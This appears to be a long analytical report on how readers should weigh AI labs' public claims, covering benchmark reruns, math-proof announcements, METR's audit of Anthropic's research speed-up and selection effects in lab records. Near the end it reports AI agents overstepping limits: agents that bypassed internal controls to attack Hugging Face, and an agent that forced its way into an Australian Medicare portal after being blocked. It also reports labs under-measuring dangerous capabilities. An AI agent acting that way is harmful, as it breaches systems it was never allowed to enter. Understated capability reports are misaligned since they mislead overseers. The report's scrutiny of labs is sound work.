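If her doubts follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 5 points, the record misses her prediction by 4 standard deviations if the lab is candid and by 10 if it isn't. The likelihood ratio in favor of candor is e^42, or more than 10^18. The record surprises her, but she still takes it as overwhelming evidence that the lab is candid, so she and the skeptic agree. A smaller standard deviation would make the ratio even larger.

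If the density in the tails instead falls with the square of the distance, the likelihood ratio is about (50/20)², or 6.25, however small her doubts become. If she started at even odds, she ends at 86 percent while the skeptic, whose expectation came true, ends near 100, leaving a permanent 14-point gap. In general, readers who expected different shares keep disagreeing if the tails fall off like a power of the distance, but not if they fall off exponentially or faster, as the normal distribution's do.

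Acemoglu and colleagues point out that power-law tails arise naturally when someone is unsure how large her own errors are. For example, a normal distribution with an unknown variance becomes a t-distribution, which has such tails. A reader is in this position if she thinks she understands what kept claims show but can't say how wrong she might be.

### Are real readers' doubts mild enough?

Readers who know roughly what a kept claim shows may still never agree, even with an infinite record, as the hard-edged bands show. With smooth doubts, the lasting gap can be small, depending on how different the readers' expectations were. With the square-law tails, expectations of 75 and 77 percent leave a final gap of only about 0.15 points, while expectations of 65 and 85 percent leave a gap of 14 points.

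Disagreement can also take a long time to return. Acemoglu and colleagues proved that if the doubts are small enough, the readers' beliefs come close together and stay close for any chosen length of time before they separate. How long they stay close in practice again depends on expectations. In the earlier example with hard-edged bands, the deferrer had a 1 percent doubt about her whole account. If she expected 77 percent and the lab keeps 75, she needs about 11,000 cases before she thinks her account is more likely wrong than right. If she expected 85 percent and the lab keeps 65, she needs about 50. In a simulation of their own example, Acemoglu and colleagues found that expected disagreement rose rapidly after about 30 observations, even when the readers knew the relevant probabilities to the third digit.

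Readers will also end up agreeing if they are certain which way the evidence points. Acemoglu and colleagues showed in 2006 that this holds for readers who are sure that A makes signal a more likely than not, and B makes b more likely than not, even if they don't know by how much. This condition can fail for AI labs, because a kept claim can count against a lab when there are already too many of them. The 2016 paper describes a similar case, in which a university president is deciding on a promotion. Three papers in a journal that she has heard publishes only exceptional work impress her, and five impress her more, but two thousand would make her doubt what she had heard about the journal. Likewise, a few accurate reports from a lab are reassuring, but two thousand without a single miss would suggest that the lab picks safe claims or that the checks are too easy. Even if more kept claims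 never lower anyone's trust, lasting disagreement remains possible, though no longer certain.

So the reply holds where readers nearly agree on what to expect from an honest lab and what to expect from a dishonest one. They may come close to this on benchmarks that anyone can rerun. The reply is much weaker for internal productivity figures and for promises. People who read a model release as advertising and people who read it as a technical report differ by far more than two points on what a confirmed claim shows. In the example at the start of the report, the skeptic thought a false announcement was ten times as likely as the deferrer did.

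### Moving apart on the same evidence

Readers like these can also change their views in opposite directions. In an example adapted from Nielsen and Stewart's coin toss, a lab is about to announce whether its new model is safe. Both readers think either announcement is equally likely, and that which one the lab makes is independent of whether it is telling the truth. The deferrer thinks there is a 90 percent chance that the lab is telling the truth, and the skeptic thinks there is a 10 percent chance. If the lab isn't telling the truth, the opposite of its announcement is true.

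Before the announcement, the deferrer and the skeptic both think the model is 50 percent likely to be safe. When the lab announces that it is safe, the deferrer goes to 90 percent and the skeptic to 10. They now differ by 80 percentage points, even though both followed Bayes' rule.

As with the two types of lab, the readers can move in opposite directions here only because they disagree about what the announcement shows. Danenberg (2026) found in *Bayesian Polarization* that two people can move apart on several questions at once even when they agree completely about what the evidence shows. Suppose the questions are whether a lab reports its results honestly and whether it keeps its promises. The skeptic gives a probability of 3/8 to the lab doing neither, 1/8 to both, and 1/4 to each mixed case. The deferrer gives 1/8 to neither, 3/8 to both, and 1/4 to each mixed case. They then learn that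 every lab has both virtues or neither, but not which is true of this lab. Each reader rules out the mixed cases and rescales the remaining probabilities, so on each question the skeptic's trust in the lab falls from 3/8 to 1/4 and the deferrer's rises from 5/8 to 3/4.

| | Skeptic before | Skeptic after | Deferrer before | Deferrer after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reports honestly | 37.5% | 25% | 62.5% | 75% |
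| Keeps promises | 37.5% | 25% | 62.5% | 75% |
| Does both | 12.5% | 25% | 37.5% | 75% |

On each separate question, the skeptic has become less trusting and the deferrer more trusting. Even unlimited evidence of the same kind would not resolve their disagreement, because it can't distinguish a lab with both virtues from a lab with neither. If the evidence could distinguish every state from every other, both would converge on the truth.

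In the last row, both readers now think it more likely that the lab is honest and keeps its promises, which illustrates one of the limits Danenberg found. With unlimited evidence, readers who agree on the likelihoods can move apart on every separate question, but not also on every combination such as "honest and keeps promises". After a single piece of evidence, they can move apart on all the separate questions and all such combinations. But no amount of evidence can move them apart on every event that becomes more likely as the lab gets better, which includes "has at least one of the two virtues". On a single scale of trust, this rules out the ordinary kind of polarization, in which the skeptic's whole distribution shifts down and the deferrer's shifts up.

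In a 1979 experiment, people who disagreed about whether the death penalty deters crime read the same mixed set of studies, and each side became more convinced. The psychologists Lee Ross and Craig Anderson later wrote that no imaginable rule for handling evidence could justify this. Nielsen and Stewart reject that conclusion, because Bayes' rule permits people to move apart after seeing the same evidence. A deferrer's continued trust in a lab after a run of broken claims therefore doesn't prove bias, and neither does a skeptic's continued distrust after a run of kept ones. Each has to ask what the other took those claims to show. If they agree on that, and their dispute is about a single question, such as how reliable the lab's benchmark scores are, then moving apart in the ordinary way means that at least one of them has departed from Bayes' rule.

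## Results that outsiders have checked

Benchmark scores are among the easiest lab claims to check, because anyone with access to a model can give it the same test. Epoch AI did this for eight developers with GPQA Diamond, a graduate-level science test. For each developer, it chose the best performer among the models released between 2023 and 2025 that it had already tested, and compared its own score with the one in the developer's release paper, blog post or documentation.

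| Model | Reported score | Rerun score | Standard error of rerun | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7 | 84.5 | 2.2 | +1.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9 | 73.2 | 3.2 | +1.7 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5 | 71.7 | 3.2 | −0.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8 | 67.0 | 2.8 | +2.8 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5 | 87.0 | 2.0 | +0.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4 | 84.8 | 2.6 | +1.6 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1 | 70.7 | 2.7 | +0.4 |
| Mistral Large | 48.6 | 51.3 | 2.7 | −2.7 |

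Epoch AI treated its own score for each of the eight models as the true value and found that chance could explain the gap in every case. The largest gaps relative to their standard errors, for Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Large, were one standard error. Chance alone produces gaps at least that large about a third of the time.

This test is easy to pass because, with standard errors of 2 to 3.2 points, a reported score has to be about 4 to 6 points off to fail. A lab that added three points to every score would usually pass on any one model.

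Pooling the models gives a sharper test. Mistral Large has to stay out of the pool, because Mistral published no score of its own and the figure in the table comes from a third party whose result the company endorsed. The other seven reported scores exceed the reruns by 1.1 points on average. The standard error of that average is

√(2.2² + 3.2² + 3.2² + 2.8² + 2.0² + 2.6² + 2.7²) / 7 ≈ 1.0

if the seven errors are independent, which is doubtful for models that all answered the same questions. The 95 percent interval then runs from about −0.9 to 3.1 points. A deferrer who believes the labs don't inflate these scores can keep that belief, and so can a skeptic who believes they inflate them by a point or two. The skeptic may add that six of the seven reported scores are higher than the reruns, although a fair coin lands heads at least six times in seven about 6 percent of the time.

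The data count strongly against an average inflation of five points. If there is an excess of one point, it could come from a mild practice such as reporting the best of several runs. Epoch AI also considered a stronger trick, in which a developer asks the model each question many times and submits the most common answer, and found no evidence of it.

If both readers count the seven scores as separate kept claims, the skeptic's estimate in the Beta model rises from 0.20 to 0.53 and the deferrer's from 0.80 to 0.88. These estimates apply to scores on a well-known test that outsiders can easily repeat. Epoch AI warns that its result may not carry over to other benchmarks, and one of the eight models shows why.

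### The right score for a different model

Llama 4 Maverick's GPQA score held up, but its LMArena rating led to one of the best-known benchmark disputes of 2025. LMArena ranks chatbots by showing people two anonymous answers and asking which they prefer. When Meta released Llama 4 in April, it advertised a rating that put Maverick second on LMArena's list. The model that earned the rating was an experimental version tuned for conversation, which Meta mentioned in its launch materials but did not release. LMArena said that Meta should have made this clearer. The downloadable version later ranked about 32nd.

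It makes more sense to keep two reliability estimates for what Meta says about its scores than to average these two results into one. Meta could tune a special version of its model to please LMArena's voters, and outsiders couldn't get that version to test it.

OpenAI's o3 is a less clear-cut case. In December 2024 OpenAI said that o3 had solved more than 25 percent of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems on which no other model had passed 2 percent. Epoch AI, which had built FrontierMath with OpenAI's funding, tested the public release of o3 in April 2025 and got about 10 percent. But OpenAI had tested an earlier version of o3 with more computing power, and the set of problems had since changed. OpenAI's December chart also included a lower figure, close to Epoch AI's result.

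The 25 percent figure may well have been accurate, but outsiders can't check it because OpenAI never released the December version. Someone who took the claim to be about that version should leave it out of the record as unresolved, while someone who took it to describe the product OpenAI was about to sell should count it as broken. Labs have long since replaced o3 and Llama 4, but newer claims raise the same difficulty.

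GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model of September 2026, has two scores on ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles that people can solve. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, published both on launch day in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026). Astra scored 62.7 percent with the foundation's standard harness, the software that passes each puzzle to the model and returns its moves, and 99.9 percent with a harness that uses OpenAI's features for managing what the model keeps in view. OpenAI's claim that Astra "saturates" the test is true only with those features.

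A reader comparing Astra with a rival needs the 62.7, because every developer's model runs in the same standard harness. The 99.9 is a better guide to what Astra can do with OpenAI's own software around it. Since the foundation published both scores with their conditions, the skeptic and the deferrer can agree on all the facts here, which they couldn't do for o3.

### Tests on which labs reported too little

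A lab has a commercial reason to want high scores on GPQA, but it also has a reason to want low scores on tests of dangerous abilities, because a high score may oblige it to add safeguards before a release. Outsiders have sometimes obtained much higher scores from a model on such tests than its developer did.

*AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* gives an example from RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. On part of it, Anthropic measured 0.21 for the model known as Claude Sonnet 3.6 and 0.24 for its successor, Sonnet 3.7. METR had already measured 0.51 for Sonnet 3.6. The gap between METR's and Anthropic's scores for Sonnet 3.6 was ten times the gap between Anthropic's scores for the two models. Anthropic noted that its scores were not directly comparable with METR's.

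The results of Meta's hacking tests were further off. When other researchers repeated some of the tests and tried harder to bring out the model's abilities, its success rate on one set of tests rose from 5 percent to 100 percent.

Testers can also lower a score by allowing fewer attempts. OpenAI and Anthropic gave their models only one attempt at AI research tasks. Anthropic had earlier planned to allow ten, reasoning that developers could probably get a model that succeeds one time in ten to succeed far more often.

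By the review's own account, its examples are cherry-picked, and they date from mid-2025 or earlier. They show that a lab's figure can be far too low, but not how often this happens or why. The labs' scores were too high where a high score helps sell the model and too low where a low score avoids trouble. A skeptic may suspect intent, but drawing out everything a model can do takes a lot of work, and the same pattern would appear if a lab merely did more of that work for its marketing than for its safety tests. Either way, a reader who corrects for hype by marking down every number a lab publishes will make the dangerous-capability figures less accurate.

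### Four questions about a proof

Mathematics ought to be where the skeptic and the deferrer agree most easily, because a proof is either valid or it isn't. But an announcement that an AI has solved a famous problem usually contains several claims, and outsiders have to check them separately:

- Is the proof correct?
- If there is a formal version that a computer can check, does it match the proof on paper?
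- Is the theorem the problem that people meant?
- Did the AI obtain the proof in the way the announcement suggests?

In October 2025 Kevin Weil, who led OpenAI's science effort, wrote on X that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten previously unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists these problems, objected that "open" on his site meant only that he knew of no solution. GPT-5 had found the solutions in papers other people had published. Weil deleted the post.

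The claim could pass the first three questions and still fail the fourth. Finding forgotten papers is useful, and mathematicians welcomed it, but it is very different from solving a problem no one else has solved.

#### Navier–Stokes

In September 2026 OpenAI announced a much larger result, a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem. The problem concerns the equations for how fluids move and is one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each. According to Head Topics' *Anthropic researcher says Claude AI produced a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, mathematicians said two months later that the proof appeared correct but that nobody had fully vetted it.

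Press accounts differ on how much OpenAI solved. Eisenstadt and Metz, in *Anthropic researcher claims AI helped solve 150-year-old Riemann hypothesis*, treat the result as a possible solution to a whole prize problem. Business Today's *Anthropic's Claude AI takes on 167 year old maths mystery*, drawing on the Guardian, describes it as a solution to part of one. The two are easy to confuse because the institute will accept a proof of any one of four statements: that smooth solutions always exist, or that they can break down, in each case either for a fluid filling all of space or for one that repeats periodically. Someone could therefore win the prize and leave other versions of the question open.

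The most bitter dispute is over how OpenAI reached its answer. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Him Solve Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that OpenAI took up the problem after hearing that rival researchers were close to solving it. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, said that OpenAI's answer followed the same route that he and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had been pursuing with Claude and OpenAI's own Codex. Some people went further and accused OpenAI of using unpublished research that mathematicians had shared with its tools. OpenAI strongly denies any wrongdoing.

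Outsiders would need OpenAI's records to learn whether its model found the route to the proof by itself or got it from Buckmaster and Alpöge, because checking the proof more carefully won't settle this. If the model found the route by itself, the proof is evidence of original mathematical ability. If the route came from Buckmaster and Alpöge, the proof shows that AI agents can complete a plan that experts have already worked out, which would still be impressive. A reader deciding what AI can now do in mathematics would want to know which of these OpenAI achieved with the 10,000 agents and $15 million it is said to have used.

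#### The Riemann Hypothesis

Alpöge himself made an even more startling claim on November 20, 2026. In a four-page note on his website, he wrote that he and Claude had proved the Riemann Hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are spread out and another of the Clay Institute's seven problems. Freedom Bunker's *Did Claude Just Solve Math’s Most Famous Problem?* (2026) quotes the note at length. Alpöge released no paper and published the proof only as code in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step of an argument.

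Lean can confirm that each step of a proof follows from the last. People still have to confirm that the code states the right problem and that the proof doesn't rely on hidden assumptions, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis*. The day after the announcement, *Century-old maths riddle on prime numbers 'solved' with AI, claims Anthropic mathematician* (2026) reported that James Maynard, an Oxford mathematician, put the chance that the proof was correct at 98 to 99 percent. His remaining doubt was whether it proved the intended hypothesis.

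Others checked the proof quickly. Andrew Sutherland of MIT told Eisenstadt and Metz that he had verified the work on his own computer and had seen at least three other verifications by professional mathematicians. On November 21, the Lean FRO, which develops the language, and the Mathlib Initiative, which supports its main library of mathematics, issued a joint statement certifying the proof. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that they used two independent tools to confirm that Alpöge's theorem matched the library's own statement of the Riemann Hypothesis. They then validated the proof, which runs to about 17 million lines, with separate proof checkers. The library's statement did not come from Alpöge or Claude, so the match answers Maynard's reservation as well as anything could short of rereading the definitions.

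The certificate covers the original Riemann Hypothesis. Alpöge also says that his method proves the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis, a much broader conjecture, but that is a separate claim.

In this case, there is no paper for the Lean proof to match. Normally people write a proof first and translate it into Lean afterwards. Computational Complexity (2026), a blog on theoretical computer science, describes how volunteers helped Terence Tao formalize a proof he had written with three colleagues. Even Anthropic's more modest result of August 2026, which concerned the same hypothesis but did not resolve it, came with a written paper. According to Anthropic, two of its mathematicians studied Claude's work while Claude and another employee produced a Lean version.

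Mathematicians know from the Riemann proof that the theorem is true, but they do not yet know why. Maynard said that no human yet fully understands the argument, and Brian Conrad, another mathematician, criticized Alpöge for releasing the proof without fully understanding it. Conrad's complaint is fair as a point about mathematical practice, but it gives no reason to doubt the theorem.

The timing gives skeptics another reason for suspicion, because Alpöge posted his note the day after Anthropic's shares began trading. He called the timing "horrible" and said that the cynical view of it was false. But his motives hardly matter to whether the proof is correct. The two readers at the start of the report disagreed about how likely a lab was to make a false announcement. Here both can ask instead how likely a false proof is to get past several independent checkers, and distrusting Anthropic is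 no reason to give a higher estimate. If they put that chance at one in 10,000, even a skeptic who had given the claim a 1 percent chance of being true should now give it a 99 percent chance.

The evidence for how Alpöge and Claude obtained the proof is almost entirely Alpöge's own account, and a Lean file doesn't record who thought of what. He says that he steered the work toward a promising setting and that Claude then supplied the decisive step, a long chain of constructions called theta lifts. He also published a timeline covering October 6 to November 16, which he says Claude compiled. The December report in International Business Times says that he used an internal version of Claude, so outsiders can't repeat the attempt with the same model.

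For readers who want to know what Claude can do, its share of the work matters more than the theorem. A reader who trusts the labs may take Alpöge's word that Claude "far outpaced" him near the end. A skeptic may suspect that Alpöge, a leading number theorist, contributed more than he realizes, and the certificate is compatible with both views.

This result may not belong in Anthropic's track record. Alpöge works for the company and asked Amodei about announcing the result, but published it himself, and Anthropic declined to comment. In August, according to ETV Bharat, the company said it did not expect the methods Claude had used by then to lead to a proof.

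The Clay Institute has not decided whether to award the prize. Its rules require publication and at least two years of scrutiny. Its president, Martin Bridson, pointed out that the institute wrote those rules before AI could do such work.

### How fast Anthropic's models are improving

Outsiders need a lab's records to check claims about the pace of its research. In 2026 Anthropic let METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examine many of its records. METR published the resulting report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), on November 5.

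Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at the point where AI speeds up research enough to produce two years of progress in one. Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that by then the company plans to have made its AI harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens inside its AI development. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic wrote that it had not reached that point. AI had sped up its research a good deal, but "not yet by a factor of 2".

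Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares the report with a private version that was less definite. The private version put the central estimate just below two and called it more likely too high than too low, but it also contained the sentence "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall."

#### What METR did and found

According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's investigation at Anthropic lasted eleven weeks, from August 12 to October 29, and occupied the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic let it use Anthropic's models for free for the work.

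The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. METR plotted the scores of Anthropic's models over time, including models the company had not released, and compared the slope since October 2025 with the slope before. Its best estimate was that progress had become 1.9 times as fast. METR also reached an overall judgment, which drew on interviews and other internal evidence as well. The published estimates vary a good deal:

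| Estimate | Pace compared with before |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 5.5, September | at least 1.5 times |
| Anthropic's card for Claude Haiku 5.5 | 1.7 times |
| METR, main benchmark analysis | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| METR, under other analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| METR, including other developers' models | 1.4 times |
| METR, overall judgment for October | about 2 times (1.3 or 3 would not surprise it) |

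Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR's main figure is higher than the one in the Haiku card because METR included newer models that Anthropic had not yet released. Someone who sees only public models could therefore miss part of the acceleration.

The lower figure of 1.4 is harder to interpret. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make the later rise look steeper than it was, or that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do. The index also consists of easily graded tasks, and gains on those may exaggerate the improvement in open-ended work.

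METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guessed, with a lot of uncertainty, that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the acceleration by October. That share matters because the threshold concerns the speed-up that comes from AI. If the pace has doubled and AI supplies 80 percent of the increase, AI alone has raised the pace by a factor of roughly 1.8. At the same share, AI alone would double the pace once the overall pace reached 2.25 times the old one, which is well within the range METR thought possible.

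Anthropic's staff gave much higher estimates in informal Slack polls in October. On average, they estimated that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence. People had answered with little effort, and a researcher who sets up experiments 12 times faster may still have to wait just as long for a training run to finish.

#### Was Anthropic's August statement right?

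On the same day, METR published a second document, its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's models as of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the early-warning threshold. Boston 25 News' *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* quotes METR's broader conclusion that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

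METR had calculated from figures in the private report that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. It thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The public sentence was consistent with Anthropic's central estimate, so calling it false would be too harsh. But it left out the doubt that Anthropic had expressed in private, which made the company look further from a threshold that carries obligations.

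Five days after METR published, Anthropic changed its position. In a November 10 filing for its stock-market listing, it wrote that it had determined it met the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, noticed that in the card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated the day before, the company did not consider that model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". He points out that both statements can be true, because in the filing Anthropic relied on the overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models.

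METR's findings should change the views of both skeptics and deferrers. A deferrer who believed the August report would have estimated the speed-up somewhat too low, and many skeptics would have estimated it lower still. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi recalls that Ryan Greenblatt, whose doubts about Amodei's numbers came up earlier, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. METR's own team had not expected substantial acceleration either. Anyone who assumed the lab would exaggerate how much AI helps it because it was preparing to sell shares was wrong about the direction of the August error.

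#### Trusting the checker

This check is weaker than a rerun of GPQA or a Lean certificate because readers can't repeat it. Anthropic had the right to redact anything not already public, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR kept control of its conclusions and could disclose where redactions mattered. It also published a list of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, but acknowledged that readers have to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

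Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a post that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other labs how to speed up too. He also wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own.

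METR also depended on Anthropic for its data. According to Brinsa, it neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models, so it analyzed Anthropic's scores without measuring them again. Its report offers little reassurance to a skeptic who thinks Anthropic might falsify internal records. But a skeptic who worries that the company describes honest records too favorably should take the report seriously, because METR saw the records and wrote its own account of them.

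There is also some evidence that METR doesn't automatically approve what it reviews. In a May review of Anthropic's previous risk report, METR (2026) found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. It objected, among other things, that Anthropic's argument overlooked the possibility of substantial acceleration before full automation. In November it contradicted the company again, on the size of the speed-up. An evaluator that wanted to please Anthropic would have been less likely to publish either verdict.

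The 26 percent figure from the start of the report remains unresolved. METR estimated how fast the models improve, not the share of research that Claude leads. McCandlish described METR's work as separate from that of the embedded evaluators.

### The cases together

These cases are here because they are well known or informative, so the share that held up is not an estimate of how reliable the labs are.

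| Claim | Checker | Verdict | Still disputed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven labs' own GPQA Diamond scores, 2023–2025 | Epoch AI | No significant difference | Whether labs inflate slightly, by a point or two |
| Llama 4 Maverick ranks second on LMArena, April 2025 | LMArena | True only of an unreleased version | Whether Meta's disclosure was adequate |
| o3 solves over 25% of FrontierMath, December 2024 | Epoch AI | Public release scored about 10% | Whether the December version reached 25% |
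| Low scores on RE-Bench (Anthropic) and hacking tests (Meta) | METR and other researchers | Models could do much more | Whether the labs' motives or their limited effort explain the gap |
| GPT-6 Astra saturates ARC-AGI-3, September 2026 | ARC Prize Foundation | 99.9% with OpenAI's features, 62.7% without | Which score to quote |
| GPT-5 solved ten open Erdős problems, October 2025 | Thomas Bloom | False: the solutions were already in print | Nothing of substance |
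| OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof, September 2026 | Mathematicians | Appears correct, not fully vetted | How much of the problem it solves, and whose ideas it used |
| Alpöge and Claude's proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, November 2026 | Lean FRO and Mathlib Initiative | Statement and proof certified | How much Claude contributed, and whether this counts as Anthropic's claim |
| AI speeds up Anthropic's research by less than a factor of 2, August 2026 | METR | Understated the acceleration | Whether the true factor was above or below 2 |

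## Why many claims amount to little evidence

The nine rows of that table cover several labs and several kinds of claim, so no lab has more than a few resolved claims of any one kind. Judging whether to trust a particular lab's forecasts, or its figures about its own productivity, requires many more cases than that. A long record can also contain much less information than its length suggests.

### How many cases it takes

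Suppose two readers want to find out whether a lab is right 90 percent of the time or only 70 percent. A kept claim favors the higher figure by 90 to 70, and a broken one favors the lower figure by 30 to 10. In bits, the weights are

kept: log₂(0.9/0.7) = +0.363

broken: log₂(0.1/0.3) = −1.585

If the lab really is right 90 percent of the time, the average case adds

0.9 × 0.363 − 0.1 × 1.585 = 0.168 bits

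This average is the expected log likelihood ratio. Evidence of 20 to 1 equals log₂ 20, or 4.32 bits, so the readers need about 4.32/0.168 ≈ 26 independent cases. If they stop as soon as the odds pass 20 to 1, they need slightly more on average, between 26 and 28, because the last kept claim usually pushes the odds a little above 20 to 1. If the lab is really right 70 percent of the time, about 20 cases are enough to show it, since a broken claim is stronger evidence than a kept one and broken claims are more frequent in that case.

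The number depends mostly on how far apart the two figures are:

| True reliability | Rival figure | Average evidence per case | Cases needed for 20 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 40% | 0.48 bits | 9 |
| 90% | 70% | 0.17 bits | 26 |
| 90% | 85% | 0.016 bits | 275 |

Luck also affects how strong the evidence is. After 26 cases, a lab that is right 90 percent of the time has only about an even chance of having produced evidence of at least 20 to 1. If two claims are broken, the evidence is 46 to 1, and if three are broken, it is 12 to 1. If five or more are broken, which happens to such a lab about 11 percent of the time, the evidence favors the wrong figure.

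A skeptic who starts at odds of 9 to 1 against the higher figure needs evidence favoring it by 180 to 1 to reach odds of 20 to 1 in its favor. That takes about 45 cases.

### Forty scores that are worth nine

Labs usually publish claims in batches. A new model comes with a table of test scores that the same staff produced with the same software and prompting choices. If they made a mistake in one score, they probably made it in others.

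Suppose outsiders check 40 scores from five releases, eight from each. Write m for the number of scores per release and ρ for the correlation between two verdicts from the same release. If ρ is 0, scores from one release are no more alike than scores from different releases. If ρ is 1, all eight hold or fail together. Survey statisticians face the same problem when they interview several people from one household, and they correct for it with a number called the design effect:

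design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

effective number of cases = number of cases ÷ design effect

To derive the formula, we score a kept claim as 1 and a broken one as 0, and call the variance of each score v. The total of eight independent scores has variance 8v. If every two scores have correlation ρ, each of the 8 × 7 ordered pairs adds ρv, and the variance becomes 8v(1 + 7ρ). At ρ = 0.5 that is 4.5 times the variance for independent scores, so the 40 scores estimate the lab's reliability only as precisely as 40/4.5, or about nine, independent ones.

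Checking more scores from the same releases adds little evidence. At this correlation, even a thousand scores from each of the five releases would provide no more evidence than ten independent cases. Outsiders checking eight scores per release would need 15 releases to match the 26 cases in the earlier example. A lab that makes four releases a year would take nearly four years to produce that many.

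The correlation of 0.5 is only an assumption, but the simple count would be about right only if the correlation were close to zero. Epoch AI avoided the problem within each lab by testing one model from each, but this also means its comparison includes only one case per lab.

Skeptics can also overcount. If a lab follows one bad disclosure policy for a year, ten late disclosures are mostly evidence about that policy.

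### When the checkable claims are the good ones

More cases can't correct for a record that leaves out the wrong claims. Suppose outsiders can check half of a lab's claims, and 95 percent of those hold. Of the half they can't check, 45 percent are true. The lab's overall reliability is

0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.45 = 0.70

but its record shows 95 percent. Two readers who use this record to decide between 90 and 70 percent will reach odds of 20 to 1 in favor of 90, the wrong answer, after about 16 cases. They will get there faster than if the lab really were right 90 percent of the time. Each further case will make them more confident and bring them closer together.

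If half of a lab's claims have been checked and 95 percent of those were true, the share of all its claims that are true could be anywhere from 47.5 to 97.5 percent without some assumption about the unchecked half. The lower figure applies if every unchecked claim is false, and the upper one if every unchecked claim is true.

A record can also make a lab look worse than it is, because critics and journalists tend to check claims that already look suspicious. Suppose 90 of a lab's 100 checkable claims are true. If outsiders check all ten false claims but only 20 of the true ones, the record will show that 20 of 30 claims, or 67 percent, were true. Someone who defers to the labs could fairly raise this objection to a list of failures such as ControlAI's.

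### Who decides what outsiders can check

The labs mostly control what evidence outsiders can see. They choose which models to release, and nobody else could rerun the December 2024 version of o3 or the internal version of Claude that Alpöge used on the Riemann Hypothesis. They hold the work records behind figures such as Anthropic's 26 percent, and they decide how much of their testing to describe. In its 2025 report on Claude Opus 4, Anthropic gave no score for one group of hacking tests. According to *AI companies’ eval reports mostly don’t support their claims*, the company wrote only that the model showed "generally higher performance" than its predecessor, which had already passed two of the three tests.

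Even a rival lab can run into these limits. When Anthropic tested OpenAI's models alongside its own, it could not use any test that required the models' private reasoning text. It also had more access to and experience with its own models, so it aimed for broad impressions of how the models behaved rather than precise comparisons.

A lab can narrow an outside investigation as well. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had bypassed internal controls and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI brought in two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research to examine the incident. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI set the terms of their review, which covered roughly the week of the breach and left out a separate compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure. Even if the researchers were right about everything they examined, readers would learn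 nothing from them about other weeks.

Labs often have good reasons to withhold information. Test questions, for example, lose their value once they leak into training data. So the skeptic can't assume that an uncheckable claim is probably false. In the example above, he could not have learned from the record that the figure for the unchecked half was 45 percent, and the deferrer had no more reason to assume that it was 95 percent.

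### What a lab leaves out

Some of the most important information about a lab never becomes a claim, because the lab does not announce it. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened from nearly 100 pages of emails and text messages that a minister tabled in parliament.

OpenAI had asked an internal agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of the company's public models, to research medical spending. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. Early on June 19, Australian time, it retrieved public and non-public data from a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance system. OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by August 12, after a retrospective review of "billions of agent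 evaluation and training runs".

On September 10, about four weeks later, OpenAI told the government by emailing an address where the public can report security problems to Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare. Staff noticed the email almost 36 hours after it arrived, and the prime minister's office did not hear of the breach until nine days after the email was sent.

The harm seems to have been limited. OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent accessed patient records, and the defence minister said the portal held only aggregated data. But Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) quotes Prime Minister Anthony Albanese saying the agent "didn't accept no for an answer" when the site blocked it. He was also deeply disappointed that OpenAI took so long to tell the government.

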